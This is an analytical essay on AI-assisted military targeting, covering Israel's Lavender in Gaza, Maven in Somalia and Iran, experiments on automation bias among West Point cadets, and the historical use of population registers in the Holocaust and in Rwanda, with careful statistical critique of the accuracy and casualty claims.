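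The two accounts are closer on some points than they sound. Both say that a person approves every strike, and both accept that any member of the military wing may be attacked, since the IDF's definition of a lawful target covers members of organized armed groups regardless of rank. The officers did not claim that Lavender launched attacks by itself, so the military's repeated denial that software "independently" selects targets doesn't rebut their account.

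The IDF and the officers disagree about what Lavender does. In April 2024, the IDF told The Guardian that it had no AI system that "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist." The officers described such a system, and a serving colonel also described it in a public lecture, without naming it. The current description of Lavender doesn't mention scores, cut-offs or error rates. The officers are more credible on this point because the colonel had no reason to invent a ranking tool and spoke before the dispute over Gaza began.

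The conflict over checking is harder to resolve. The officers said the army gave them permission to skip the independent examination. That is a stronger claim than saying practice in October 2023 fell short of a written procedure, which would be no surprise. A procedure in force in 2026 can't settle what superiors told officers three years earlier, but logs showing which files analysts opened, and for how long, probably could.

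Interviewees in *NAZA* and the Israeli military contradict each other most plainly on fixed numbers of civilian casualties. One interviewee said that "Twenty Naza became a benchmark," using the Hebrew acronym for collateral damage (The National, 2026). The military replied that its "binding directives" had never given automatic authorization for a fixed number of civilians, such as 20 for a junior operative or 200 for a senior commander (Ben Kimon, 2026, *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at ‘NAZA’ film*). One of these statements is wrong unless the number came from an operational order that the military does not count as a binding directive.

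The IDF also questions the witnesses, saying that nobody can verify whether the people in the film served at all and that junior intelligence soldiers would not have known about many of the matters they discuss. It later added that most of the interviewees saw only the first stages of targeting, before the operational staff planned and approved a strike. That is a reasonable caution about testimony on how commanders weighed civilian harm. It applies less to A. and B. in the 2024 investigation, who served in target operation rooms, and not at all to testimony on how officers checked Lavender's output, which is intelligence work. The film draws on 24 soldiers, but Abraham and Szor had published some of their testimony in earlier articles, so adding them to the original six could count some people twice.

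### What 90 percent accuracy meant

The 90 percent figure is an estimate of precision. If it held for the longest list, which had 37,000 people, 3,700 of them were there by mistake. Officers knew this, and one said that "mistakes were treated statistically." Another defended the policy by saying that in war there is no time to build a case against every junior militant.

A precision of 90 percent is possible in Gaza because fighters made up one or two percent of the population. Wrongly flagging 3,700 of Gaza's 2.3 million residents is a false alarm rate of about 0.16 percent. The NSA's courier search had a similar rate, 0.18 percent, but its list consisted almost entirely of false alarms because Al Qaeda couriers were extremely rare among the users of 55 million Pakistani phones.

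The sample size is not a serious problem either. With 300 people, sampling error alone would put the true accuracy between about 87 and 93 percent, which means 2,400 to 5,000 mistakes on a list of 37,000.

Lavender's reported 90 percent accuracy depends on what the checkers counted as correct. +972 Magazine describes the figure in one place as accuracy in identifying "affiliation with Hamas" and in another says that the remaining 10 percent did not belong to the military wing. These are different tests, because Hamas governed Gaza and a traffic policeman could be affiliated with it without ever having fought. If the checkers used the term "operative" as loosely as the people who assembled the training data, they would have counted flagging him as correct. They also needed evidence to check against, and for junior men whom Israel had not tracked, the files may have held little beyond the records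 Lavender had already used.

If 90 percent of the 37,000 people Lavender marked were fighters, it found 33,300 of them. According to The Guardian, American and Israeli estimates before the war put Hamas's military wing at 25,000 to 30,000 people, so even a list of every Hamas fighter would have fallen short. Islamic Jihad could have made up the difference. A later Israeli database lists about 12,700 of its members, which would bring the two groups to between 38,000 and 43,000. Lavender would then have had to find 78 to 88 percent of all the fighters in Gaza, or 70 percent if the total is the 47,653 members of the two groups named in the same database. Israel watched Gaza closely enough for this to be possible, but it would be a remarkable result for men whose names the army did not know in September. It seems more likely that precision was lower on the longest list, or that many of the people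 counted as correct belonged to Hamas but not to its military wing.

The officers did not say which cut-off the army was using when it took the sample, and precision usually falls when the cut-off is lowered. As a hypothetical example, suppose the list had 20,000 names when the staff checked it and 90 percent were members. If the army then lowered the cut-off and only half of the next 17,000 were members, precision on the full list would be 72 percent, with 10,500 people on it by mistake. The army could have measured the actual precision by repeating the check after each change, but none of the officers mentioned that it did.

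The sample also measured whether names had been flagged correctly, which doesn't establish who would be killed, because a strike hits whoever is in the house. If a correctly flagged man lent his phone to his brother the following week, he would still count as a success in the sample, but the bomb might kill his brother.

### The leaked count of dead fighters

+972 Magazine's *Israeli army database suggests at least 83% of Gaza dead were civilians*, a joint investigation with Local Call and the Guardian, reports on an Israeli military intelligence database of 47,653 people whom the army considers active in the two military wings. As of May 2025, the army had recorded 7,330 of them as certainly dead and 1,570 as probably dead, or 8,900 in total. Gaza's Health Ministry had counted about 53,000 deaths by then. If that count includes all 8,900 and everyone else in it was a civilian, civilians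 made up 83 percent of the dead. Counting only the 7,330 certain deaths raises the share to 86 percent.

The second assumption is too strong, as the intelligence sources pointed out. The database leaves out fighters whom the army killed but could not name, and people who fought without belonging to either group. But only a large number of them would lower the civilian share much. In December 2023, an Israeli military spokesman gave a ratio of two civilians killed for every fighter. For that to be right, the army would have had to kill about 8,800 unnamed fighters, nearly as many as the named ones. If the army had killed 20,000 militants, as Halevi said in January 2025, 62 percent of the 53,000 dead would still have been civilians. The ministry has probably also missed deaths, perhaps tens of thousands, which could raise the civilian share again.

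Some of the higher Israeli counts came from commanders reporting how many "terrorists" their troops had killed. A battalion in Rafah recorded about 100 dead Palestinians as terrorists, but one of its officers testified that all but two had been unarmed. An intelligence source who had accompanied troops said, "People are promoted to the rank of terrorist after their death." The American practice of presuming that dead men of fighting age were combatants had the same effect. The database is better evidence because it links each death recorded as certain to a specific piece of intelligence.

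The military confirmed the database exists and at first did not dispute the figures. Three weeks later, after the Guardian asked about the same data, it said the figures were incorrect but gave no others. By September 2026, health authorities in Gaza put total deaths above 73,000.

The database cannot show how many people died because of Lavender. Its totals cover the whole war, including tank fire, ground battles, attacks on buildings and strikes on senior commanders whom officers had identified by hand. The journalists received totals without names, so they could not check how many of the 8,900 people had been flagged by Lavender. They also could not look for people whom Lavender flagged and the army killed but who are not listed as members of either group. Those cases would reveal the most about Lavender's errors.

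### The model, the permitted toll and the choice of homes

People can die in such a campaign because the model is wrong about a man, because commanders accept a large number of civilian deaths for each target, or because the army attacks men while they are with their families. To see how much each of these could matter, suppose the army carries out 1,000 strikes, and each kills the targeted man and everyone with him. Suppose also that none of the people with him are fighters. The first row assumes ten other people in the house, the number A. used to explain why most of the dead were women and children.

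| Situation | Fighters killed | Wrongly flagged men killed | Others killed | Civilian share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At home with 10 others, 90% precision | 900 | 100 | 10,000 | 92% |
| At home with 10 others, 50% precision | 500 | 500 | 10,000 | 95% |
| At home with 10 others, 100% precision | 1,000 | 0 | 10,000 | 91% |
| At home with 5 others, 90% precision | 900 | 100 | 5,000 | 85% |
| Away from home with 1 other, 90% precision | 900 | 100 | 1,000 | 55% |

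A perfect model would hardly change the civilian share of deaths. In the first row, only 1,100 of the 10,100 civilian deaths result from the model's mistakes: the 100 wrongly flagged men and the 1,000 people in their homes. Limiting the expected toll to five would halve the number of other people killed. In practice it would also prevent many strikes, as B. found when the limit dropped. Attacking the men away from home would save the most lives.

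The military says that Hamas places its fighters among civilians and uses them as human shields. The six officers partly agreed, and described tunnels under schools and hospitals. But they said that in this campaign the army chose to bomb men in houses where there was no military activity. "It's much easier to bomb a family's home," A. said. The best military argument for striking a junior fighter at home is that he may be impossible to find anywhere else if he spends his days in a tunnel. That does not explain why killing such unimportant men, whom one officer called "garbage targets," was worth 15 or 20 civilian lives each.

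UN figures from the first month of the war suggest how deadly attacks on homes were. More than half of the dead, 6,120 people, belonged to 1,340 families that lost more than one member, and 312 families lost more than ten. They also include families killed in other kinds of attacks, so the figures do not measure the effects of Where's Daddy? or Lavender.

The model's errors may have mattered less than the length of its list. Checking each man by hand had produced a few dozen names, far too few for thousands of strikes on homes. Ben Daniel argues that Israel's leaders already intended mass killing, and that AI gave them the means and made the bombing look like thousands of separate, legally defensible decisions. The exchange between Netanyahu and Halevi supports part of this, since the demand for more bombing came before the targets were available. But it suggests that the government might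 have bombed heavily even without any names.

Whether the list increased deaths depends on what the army would have bombed without it. The officer who coined "garbage targets" thought bombing them was more ethical than toppling evacuated high-rises for deterrence. But a family home is full at night, so bombing it is likely to kill more people than toppling a nearly empty tower. If the army would otherwise have toppled such towers, the list probably led to many more deaths. If it would have shelled whole neighborhoods without warning, the list may have saved some lives.

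Gaza also shows how a list of fighters can expand into the wider community without selecting anyone by ethnicity. Almost everyone Lavender scored was Palestinian, so ethnicity could not raise one resident's score above another's. The list could still grow to include civil defense workers, because the army counted them as operatives, and militants' relatives, because they resembled the militants in the data. The army's decision to strike targets at home also exposed their wives and children to attack, whatever their own scores were. A UN commission and several human rights groups have concluded that Israel committed genocide, a finding that depends on intent and on far more than its targeting software.

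## What human review adds when machines propose targets faster

The Israeli military and the officers who described Lavender agree that a person approved every strike. How much this protects people depends on whether the reviewer could have noticed a mistake, and the officer who spent about 20 seconds on each target did not think he could. Witnesses at a congressional hearing in September 2026 warned that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

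Maven, which has the longest American record, is a different kind of system from Lavender. It mostly detects objects in images and combines data from many sources. Its designers also wanted it to analyze people's routines, but no public account describes it ranking a whole population by resemblance to fighters. Its history is therefore more relevant to speed and checking than to profiling.

### How a reviewer can miss a mistake

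Suppose 20 analysts each spend eight hours a day reviewing proposed targets, which gives them 9,600 minutes in total.

| Proposals per day | Time for each, one reviewer | Time for each, two reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3 hours 12 minutes | 1 hour 36 minutes |
| 200 | 48 minutes | 24 minutes |
| 1,000 | just under 10 minutes | just under 5 minutes |
| 5,000 | just under 2 minutes | just under 1 minute |

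The army would need 125 analysts to spend an hour on each of 1,000 proposals. American targeting teams have instead become smaller. Vice Admiral Whitworth, then head of the agency that runs Maven, said that a 20-person team using the system had outperformed the 2,000-strong cell behind the 2003 invasion of Iraq, according to Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026). Even at equal output, a target that once took 100 minutes of staff time would now get one minute. Whitworth also said Maven could make 1,000 targeting decisions an hour. The same 20 people would have 72 seconds to check each one, though nobody has said that the team works at that rate.

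Some of the time saved comes from clerical work. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reports that Maven lets staff plan a strike by clicking and dragging within a single program. Analysts who no longer copy coordinates between systems could spend that time reviewing the evidence, unless their commanders use it to process more targets.

When reviewers have to hurry, they can approve many more wrong targets. Suppose, hypothetically, that 10 percent of proposals are wrong. With 200 proposals a day, careful reviewers catch 60 percent of the 20 wrong ones and approve the other eight. With 1,000 a day, hurried reviewers catch only 10 percent of the 100 wrong ones and approve the other 90. Wrong approvals rise about elevenfold, while proposals rise only fivefold.

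More time won't help much if the reviewer sees only the software's conclusion. Seeing the file may not be enough either if it holds the same records the software used. A reviewer who confirms that a man phoned three fighters still hasn't checked whether he is a fighter himself. And some checks, such as listening for a male voice in Gaza, cannot detect the most likely error, which is mistaking a civilian man for a fighter.

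### Experiments on trusting and distrusting machines

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's proposal without adequate checking. Its opposite, algorithm aversion, is the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is good. Aversion can also be deadly, as in 1988, when the crew of the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner after rejecting the ship's combat system, which had correctly identified the plane as civilian. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) recount that case in *What is Human in Judgment?* and describe what they call the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population.

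The researchers tested 236 cadets at West Point, the U.S. Army's academy, in May 2025 and compared them with 702 members of the public from nine countries, all aged 25 or younger and with some university education. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then received advice, described as coming from either an AI or a human analyst, and could keep or change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing.

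The main results come from the easier rounds with AI advice, in which participants could see enough to work out the right answer.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice rounds | 77% | 52% |
| Switched to the AI's wrong answer, share of all these rounds | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Switched to the AI's wrong answer, share of rounds with wrong advice (adjusted) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not switch when the AI was right, share of all these rounds | 44.4% | 45.1% |

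Cadets were less than half as likely as the public to be misled, after adjustment for differences in age, sex, practice scores and knowledge of AI. The estimates are uncertain, but their 95 percent ranges (4.4 to 12.1 percent for cadets and 15.0 to 21.3 percent for the public) do not overlap. The public's practice scores were barely better than guessing, which makes deferring to an adviser more reasonable, but adjusting for those scores did not remove the gap.

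The last row of the table is doubtful evidence of the widespread algorithm aversion that Kahn and colleagues see in it, because their analysis seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet. They describe the analysis as limited to rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant. But the cadets played 1,180 easy rounds, and four of the nine experimental conditions involved an AI, so about 524 rounds should have had any AI advice. The analysis covers nearly as many, 516. If it does include rounds in which the AI agreed, a cadet who was right and kept the same answer after hearing that the AI agreed would count as rejecting good advice.

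The same problem probably makes the measured rate of automation bias too low. The total includes rounds in which the participant was already wrong and the AI agreed, so there was no correct answer to abandon. Reviewers who start out right and then see a wrong answer from the AI are probably misled more than 8 percent of the time.

Cadets also changed their answers more often when the researchers described the adviser, human or AI, as extensively tested (8.5 percent of the time) than when they described it as still in testing (4.6 percent). In the experiment, the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right. Kahn and colleagues see the cadets' response as good calibration, which it would be if the description were accurate. A commander who tells reviewers that a system is well tested may therefore get fewer corrections whether or not the testing was any good. Accuracy itself can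 have this effect. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate machines than with machines whose accuracy varied.

The public sample came from an earlier survey by Horowitz and Kahn, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), which gave the same task in 2022 to 9,000 adults in the United States, Britain, France, Sweden, Australia, Japan, South Korea, and the cities of China and Russia. In this larger group, people switched more often when the adviser was described as well tested. Automation bias also followed a pattern like the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject are overconfident and those who know more judge better. But the survey included very few people who knew much about AI. Only 25 of the 9,000 correctly answered both questions testing their knowledge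 of it.

The West Point result is encouraging, but it doesn't establish how analysts behave in war. The cadets volunteered for a 12-minute survey in return for a little course credit. They had the relevant evidence in front of them, and no superior was demanding more targets. The experiment also didn't isolate the effect of training, since cadets differ from other students in many ways.

Orders can matter more than an operator's psychology. Kahn and colleagues point out that if standard procedures tell personnel to trust software more than its accuracy warrants, the organization is at fault rather than a biased operator. The officers in Gaza described something close to this. Kahn and colleagues doubt the reports that Israeli operators had only seconds to decide, and think the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence that commanders had chosen to accept. The reports and this explanation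 could both be true, because a commander who has already accepted a 10 percent error rate has little reason to require longer checks.

### Maven in Somalia

Drawing on a book by the journalist Katrina Manson, Shabibi (2026) reports in *Maven's dawn* that Maven's software reached American forces at Baledogle Airbase in Somalia in December 2017. Its developers had first trained the software on thousands of hours of drone footage from the country. The project's integration lead told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known American wars.

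Airwars has counted alleged American strikes in Somalia since 2007. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026) gives its figures for the two years on either side of Maven's arrival:

| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged U.S. strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, at least | 25 | 79 |
| Civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
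| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Deaths per strike rose by about a third. At the earlier rate, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so roughly 35 of the 54 additional deaths reflect the larger number of strikes and 19 reflect deadlier ones. The increase in strikes fits Maven's purpose of finding more targets and speeding up attacks. The evidence that strikes became deadlier is weaker. With only 64 strikes in the earlier period, chance alone could explain the increase from one in seven to one in five.

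According to The Intercept (2020), the rules also changed in March 2017, when President Donald Trump designated parts of Somalia an "area of active hostilities" and so removed the requirement of near certainty that no civilian would be harmed. Previously, a target also had to pose a threat to the United States. The Nation's *Death From Above* explains that the military could now attack anyone it deemed a member of Al Shabaab, the main insurgent group, with less vetting by other agencies. General Waldhauser, then head of U.S. Africa Command, said the looser rules let the military pursue targets faster, which would have increased the number of strikes even without any software. In The Continent's *A US drone killed a Somali mother and her daughter*, a person familiar with the strikes recalls that crews in Afghanistan normally had to meet five conditions before firing, and that the conditions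 were looser in Africa.

The timing could help separate the two explanations, because American forces in Somalia had the looser rules but not Maven for about nine months in 2017. If deaths per strike rose during those months and then stayed level after December, the rules would be the more likely cause. If they rose only after December, the software would become a more likely cause. The published comparison includes those nine months in the "before" period, so it can't distinguish between these patterns. Even a finer breakdown would rest on few strikes, and lower-level commanders gained authority to approve attacks around the same time.

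The death counts are also uncertain. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* lists at least 91 civilian deaths since 2007 from incidents with fair or confirmed evidence. The counts for the two periods in the Maven comparison add up to 104, so they probably include allegations with weaker evidence. The United States has confirmed only five deaths.

Shabibi correctly concludes that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm in Somalia, but these figures don't show that it increased harm either. A new comparison would be harder to make now. The United States carried out at least 104 strikes in Somalia in the first eleven months of 2026, but Africa Command stopped publishing casualty estimates and civilian harm assessments in 2025 (DeCamp, 2026, *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year*).

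### Two strikes in Syria and Iraq

Individual cases can show where in the process an error arose. In 2019, Maven correctly detected a vehicle at Barisha, Syria, 300 meters from the compound where American forces were raiding the home of the Islamic State's leader. If the men inside the vehicle were farm workers, as the survivor said, the ground commander who called in the attack made the fatal mistake by deciding that they were hostile. Detection software can work correctly and still get people killed by drawing attention to them when nobody has time to find out who they are.

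In February 2024, American aircraft struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria after a drone attack killed three Americans in Jordan. Schuyler Moore, U.S. Central Command's chief technology officer, said Maven had helped identify targets. The military later accepted that one strike had unintentionally killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student who was standing near a parked car.

When Airwars and The Independent asked whether AI had contributed, a spokesperson first replied that there was no indication of its use at any point in the targeting process, then said the military had "no way of knowing" whether this was one of the strikes Moore had described. Both statements can be true if investigators never checked whether AI was used. Airwars has reviewed hundreds of American civilian harm assessments and found none that examined the technology used to select the target. Yet by 2025,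 according to Whitworth, the agency behind Maven was attaching a standard label to intelligence products made with AI. The military could presumably keep that label with the target file until after the strike.

### The Minab school

Maven supported almost all of the roughly 13,500 American strikes in the 2026 Iran campaign, according to Hudson's *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026). The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* says the system combined radar signals, satellite and drone images, and intercepted communications into one picture, and matched targets to the units best placed to strike them. None of this required profiling individuals, and the campaign's deadliest known error concerned what a building was used for.

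The elementary school in Minab stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Citing Amnesty International, Livingstone (2026) reports in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* that the school had once been inside the base's perimeter but that a wall separated them by 2016. Commercial satellite images from 2018 showed brightly colored walls and a soccer field. An American analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them in a system not connected to the main military intelligence database. 凤凰网 reports these details in *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese summary of American reporting.

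According to *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), that reporting was a Bloomberg investigation based on officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review. The officials blamed flawed intelligence, old imagery, staffing cuts and overreliance on AI. Erfan's headline goes too far by singling out AI. In March, Semafor's sources had instead blamed people, and said reviewers with outdated information had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared new satellite images with old ones. It is unclear whether anyone asked for such a comparison.

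The accounts are more consistent than their headlines. Some Central Command staff reportedly expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information in the underlying intelligence. Palantir responded that it was not responsible for that data or for finding flaws in it. If the report is right, staff took the lack of a warning as a sign that a person or the software had checked the intelligence. Psychologists call this an error of omission, meaning that people fail to act because a machine gave no alert. The West Point experiment did not test for this error, because cadets could be misled only by bad advice, not by a missing alert.

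Senior commanders may have bypassed database alerts that intelligence on targets in Iran was out of date. The claim comes from Press TV's *US ignored intelligence warnings before triple-tap strike on Minab school* (2026), an Iranian state broadcaster's account of a CNN report. Such an alert is different from the analyst's note about a school, so commanders could have seen one and not the other. If they did override the alerts, better software would have done little good unless someone had the time and authority to act on its warnings.

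Time was short, and planners had reportedly added hundreds of locations to lists of potential targets in the weeks before the war, according to Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*, which cites The Washington Post. *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026) reports that the Pentagon had also cut key staff who worked on protecting civilians and scrapped a records database. But even with more time, a reviewer would not have found the 2019 note in the main database. The reviewer would have needed fresh images or access to the other system.

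Nobody outside the government knows whether software proposed the school as a target or passed along an old entry. The Decoder reports that Claude, the language model in Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day of the war. The New York Times (2026) reports that Claude helps to identify points of interest but does not directly create targets. The two accounts may differ partly in wording, and neither establishes that Claude had anything to do with the school. The public also doesn't know who reviewed this target, how long the review took, or what the reviewers could see.

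### The case that software makes strikes more accurate

A Palantir spokesperson told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology is critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war." The argument for this is plausible. Software can search far more footage than people can, and might find a family in a courtyard as readily as a truck. It can also combine records held by different offices. Minab supports the argument in one respect, since a system that connected the analyst's note to the target file might have saved the school.

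The published measurements are less favorable. According to 2024 Pentagon data cited by Air Force Times, Maven correctly identified objects about 60 percent of the time, and less than 30 percent in bad conditions, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. These figures may be out of date, because image recognition has improved quickly. They also compare the machine with analysts, but it would be more useful to compare analysts working with the machine to analysts working alone. Moore herself described the benefit of algorithms as speed, which makes strikes more accurate only if people use the time saved to check more.

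Testing the claim would require the Pentagon to disclose, for each strike, whether AI proposed or ranked the target, how old the intelligence was, how long people reviewed it and whether civilians died. The Pentagon would also have to disclose how many proposals reviewers rejected, and why. A rejection rate close to zero could mean excellent software or inattentive reviewers. The military could tell which by adding proposals it knows are wrong to the queue and counting how many the reviewers catch.

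Researchers could then compare strikes with and without AI in the same country, under the same rules and against similar targets. If 20 percent of strikes without AI and 10 percent of strikes with it harmed civilians, about 200 strikes of each kind would usually be enough to detect the difference. The Iran campaign had far more strikes than that, but Maven supported nearly all of them, leaving almost none without AI for comparison. Researchers would have to use earlier campaigns, where the military says it cannot always tell which strikes involved AI, or compare targets within Iran that reviewers spent different amounts of time checking.

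## Registers, identity cards and lists in past mass killing and repression

It is also hard to tell whether population records made earlier mass killings worse, because historians seldom have a similar case without the records for comparison. Seltzer and Anderson (2001), in *The Dark Side of Numbers*, collected ten cases in which officials used population data in major human rights abuses, or tried to. Six of them concern the Holocaust. These cases show that perpetrators wanted the data, but not how many victims would have escaped without it.

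Data can be used to locate members of a group even if it does not include names. In 1942 the U.S. Census Bureau helped the army remove Japanese Americans from the West Coast by supplying counts for small areas and maps of how many lived on each city block, which showed the army which streets to send soldiers to.

### The Dutch population register

The Netherlands is the best-known example used to support the claim that population registers lead to more deaths. Before the German invasion of 1940, Dutch officials had built a register that followed every resident "from cradle to grave," to simplify municipal administration and help social research. In January 1941 the German administration ordered everyone with at least one Jewish grandparent to register. Hardly anyone is known to have refused. Of the 160,820 people who registered, the Germans classed 140,001 as Jews, mainly those with three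 or more Jewish grandparents.

Croes (2006) reports in *The Holocaust in the Netherlands and the Rate of Jewish Survival* that local officials copied the details from the forms into the population register and sent the forms to a national office in The Hague, which made two card catalogs of Jews. One went to the German agency that selected people for Westerbork, the transit camp from which trains began leaving for the death camps in July 1942. The catalogs took months to produce, and the German security police did not want to wait, so they ordered municipalities to hand over their own lists.

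About 73 percent of Jews in the Netherlands died, compared with 40 percent in Belgium and 25 percent in France. Seltzer and Anderson argue that the registers and the related identity cards played an important part. But the three countries also differed in other ways. The SS and the Nazi Party had more power in the Netherlands, which had a German civilian administration, than in Belgium and France, which had military ones. Adolf Eichmann's office also set a higher initial deportation target for the Netherlands relative to its Jewish population. In June 1942 the targets were 40,000 Jews from the Netherlands, 10,000 from Belgium and 40,000 from occupied France. These were about 29 percent of the Jews in the Netherlands, 15 percent of those in Belgium and 13 percent of those in France.

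A comparison within one country avoids most of these differences. Seltzer and Anderson report that Jewish refugees in the Netherlands died at a lower rate than Dutch Jews, and think the best explanation is that many refugees avoided registering. Croes and Peter Tammes checked survival by matching municipal lists from 1941 and 1942 against a memorial book of the dead. They found no difference nationwide between German and Dutch Jews, although German Jews survived more often in Amsterdam, where some held posts on the Jewish Council. Jews of other nationalities also survived more often. This weakens the argument about refugees but does not quite refute it, because anyone who never registered would be missing from the lists that Croes and Tammes used.

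Their data also shows how much survival varied between towns that had all registered their Jewish residents in the same way:

| Municipality | Jews on the lists | Survived |
|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam | 77,252 | 25% |
| The Hague | 13,829 | 35% |
| Rotterdam | 8,368 | 24% |
| Utrecht | 1,908 | 46% |
| Enschede | 1,264 | 52% |
| Winschoten | 430 | 12% |

Croes goes too far in concluding that near-complete registration cannot explain the low survival rate of Jews in the Netherlands. Because registration was near-complete everywhere, it cannot explain why a larger share of Jews survived in Enschede than in Winschoten, but it could have reduced survival in both. If the lists had lowered the survival rate by 20 percentage points in every town, the differences between towns would be the same. The variation does rule out the stronger claim that being on the list made a person's death certain.

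Some of the variation came from the searchers. Fewer Jews survived where more of the local police were pro-German. In the province of Utrecht, where the hunt for people in hiding began late, 51 percent of Jews survived. Survival was also higher where more Jews had converted to Christianity, apparently because converts had Christian friends who could help others too.

Croes estimates that at least 28,000 Jews in the Netherlands went into hiding and that the police and their helpers caught at least 12,000 of them. In Belgium, where about as many hid, the police and their helpers caught at most 8,240. A card with an old address was little help in finding someone who had left that address, so the searchers needed informers. In Amsterdam, a group of 54 Dutch Nazis working for bounties seized about 8,370 Jews, some of them in hiding.

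The Dutch register was probably most useful to the Germans before Jews went into hiding. It allowed them to summon Jews by name. About half of those summoned in Amsterdam from September 1942 failed to appear, but the police could then look for them at home. Dutch identity cards were also hard to forge, which made it more dangerous to live under a false name. So the register probably raised the death toll, but nobody has been able to separate its effect from that of the police and the German administration.

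### Punch cards

In *IBM and the Holocaust* (2001), the journalist Edwin Black argued that punch-card machines from IBM's German subsidiary let the Nazis find their victims quickly. Clerks recorded census answers as holes in cards, which the machines sorted and counted. In the German census of 1933, the code for a Jew was 3. Black also argued that the technology explained why so many more Jews died in the Netherlands, where officials used it to register them, than in France, where the official in charge of the machines never delivered the lists.

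Friedländer (2001), in *Was IBM Good For the Jews?*, challenges Black's comparison by pointing out that foreign Jews in France were far more likely to be deported than French Jews, although the police had no punch-card list of either group. The police still found the foreigners' names and addresses. The historian David Cesarani adds that Black ignored differences in the type of occupation, the terrain and the timing of the deportations, and that the machines only sped up the processing of data that people had collected.

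Historians still disagree about whether the authorities in Germany itself used machine-sorted lists for deportations. Friedländer accepts that such lists were probably the basis for deportations from Germany and the territories it annexed. Kistermann (1997), in *Locating the victims*, disputes that the authorities used census results in this way. The United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Locating the Victims* says that the machines could provide totals, such as the number of Jews in a city, but that officials found individuals through local knowledge and paper records, including Jewish communities' membership lists, parish and tax records, and police registries. With these sources, the German police could probably have found most of the same people without the machines.

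About three quarters of the six million victims lived in Poland, the Baltic states and the Soviet Union, where the Germans had much less use for such technology. In 1939 they processed a census of Jews in Warsaw within two days, probably by machine, and used it to limit food supplies and conscript labor. But when the deportations began in July 1942, the Jewish police rounded up 6,000 people a day without needing an alphabetical list. In most of Eastern Europe, Friedländer writes, the Germans ordered Jews to report to a set place at a set time. Many lived in mostly Jewish communities that were easy to find, and local people often pointed out the rest.

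### Identity cards in Rwanda

In the 1930s, under Belgian rule, the identity booklets that Rwandans carried began to record whether the holder was Hutu, Tutsi or Twa. Piton (2019) explains in *Le papier conjure-t-il la menace ?* that governments after independence kept this entry, partly to enforce quotas that limited Tutsi access to schools and jobs. In the early 1990s President Juvénal Habyarimana announced that he would remove ethnicity from the cards, but he never did. Extremist newspapers opposed the change and also complained that Tutsi were forging the cards to pass as Hutu.

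Local governments, called communes, kept matching registers and reported each ethnic group's population every month. After Habyarimana's death on April 6, 1994, Hutu extremists in the army, government and militias led a genocide that killed between 800,000 and a million people in about three months, most of them Tutsi. Human Rights Watch's *The Organization* describes a prefect who took time during the killing to check his communes' population figures and found that one had reported an increase of 52 Tutsi women and girls instead of 53.

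On the first morning of the Rwandan genocide, soldiers in the capital, Kigali, had lists of prominent opponents, both Hutu and Tutsi. Across the country, guards at roadblocks checked the ethnicity on travelers' identity cards. Before attacking people who had taken refuge in churches, schools and hospitals, soldiers or militiamen often checked papers and let Hutu leave, according to Human Rights Watch.

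The cards probably mattered most among strangers. A Tutsi who had fled to a district where nobody knew her could still be caught at a roadblock because her card listed her ethnic group. Without cards, the guards would have had to let more Tutsi through or kill more Hutu.

Even so, a card did not settle whether someone would be treated as Hutu or Tutsi. Piton recounts a case first described by the political scientist Timothy Longman. A young woman named Claudette had a Hutu card and had faced little discrimination. During the genocide, neighbors heard rumors about her family and sent a delegation to her father's home region, which reported that her grandfather had once been known as a Tutsi. The killers then murdered her father and grandfather. In another commune, a mayor traced a family back three generations to a file from 1948, found a Hutu great-grandfather and ruled that nobody should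 harm the children.

Much of the killing did not depend on identity cards. Soldiers in Kigali went from house to house. Neighbors knew who was Tutsi, and guards also judged people by their faces and build, sometimes mistaking Hutu for Tutsi. The deadliest massacres, from April 11 to May 1, took place where Tutsi had gathered for safety, often because officials had promised to protect them.

Seltzer and Anderson consider it established that the killers used the register, but wrote in 2001 that nobody had yet worked out its role in detail. Every commune in Rwanda had a register, so it is difficult to compare places with and without one. Neighboring Burundi allows a rough comparison, because it has the same ethnic groups but its governments after independence did not put ethnicity on identity cards. Yet in 1972 its Tutsi-led army killed at least 100,000 Hutu, including much of the educated class.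 Killing on this scale therefore does not require ethnic identity cards, though the cards may help to explain why so few Tutsi in Rwanda escaped.

### Quotas and the Phoenix program

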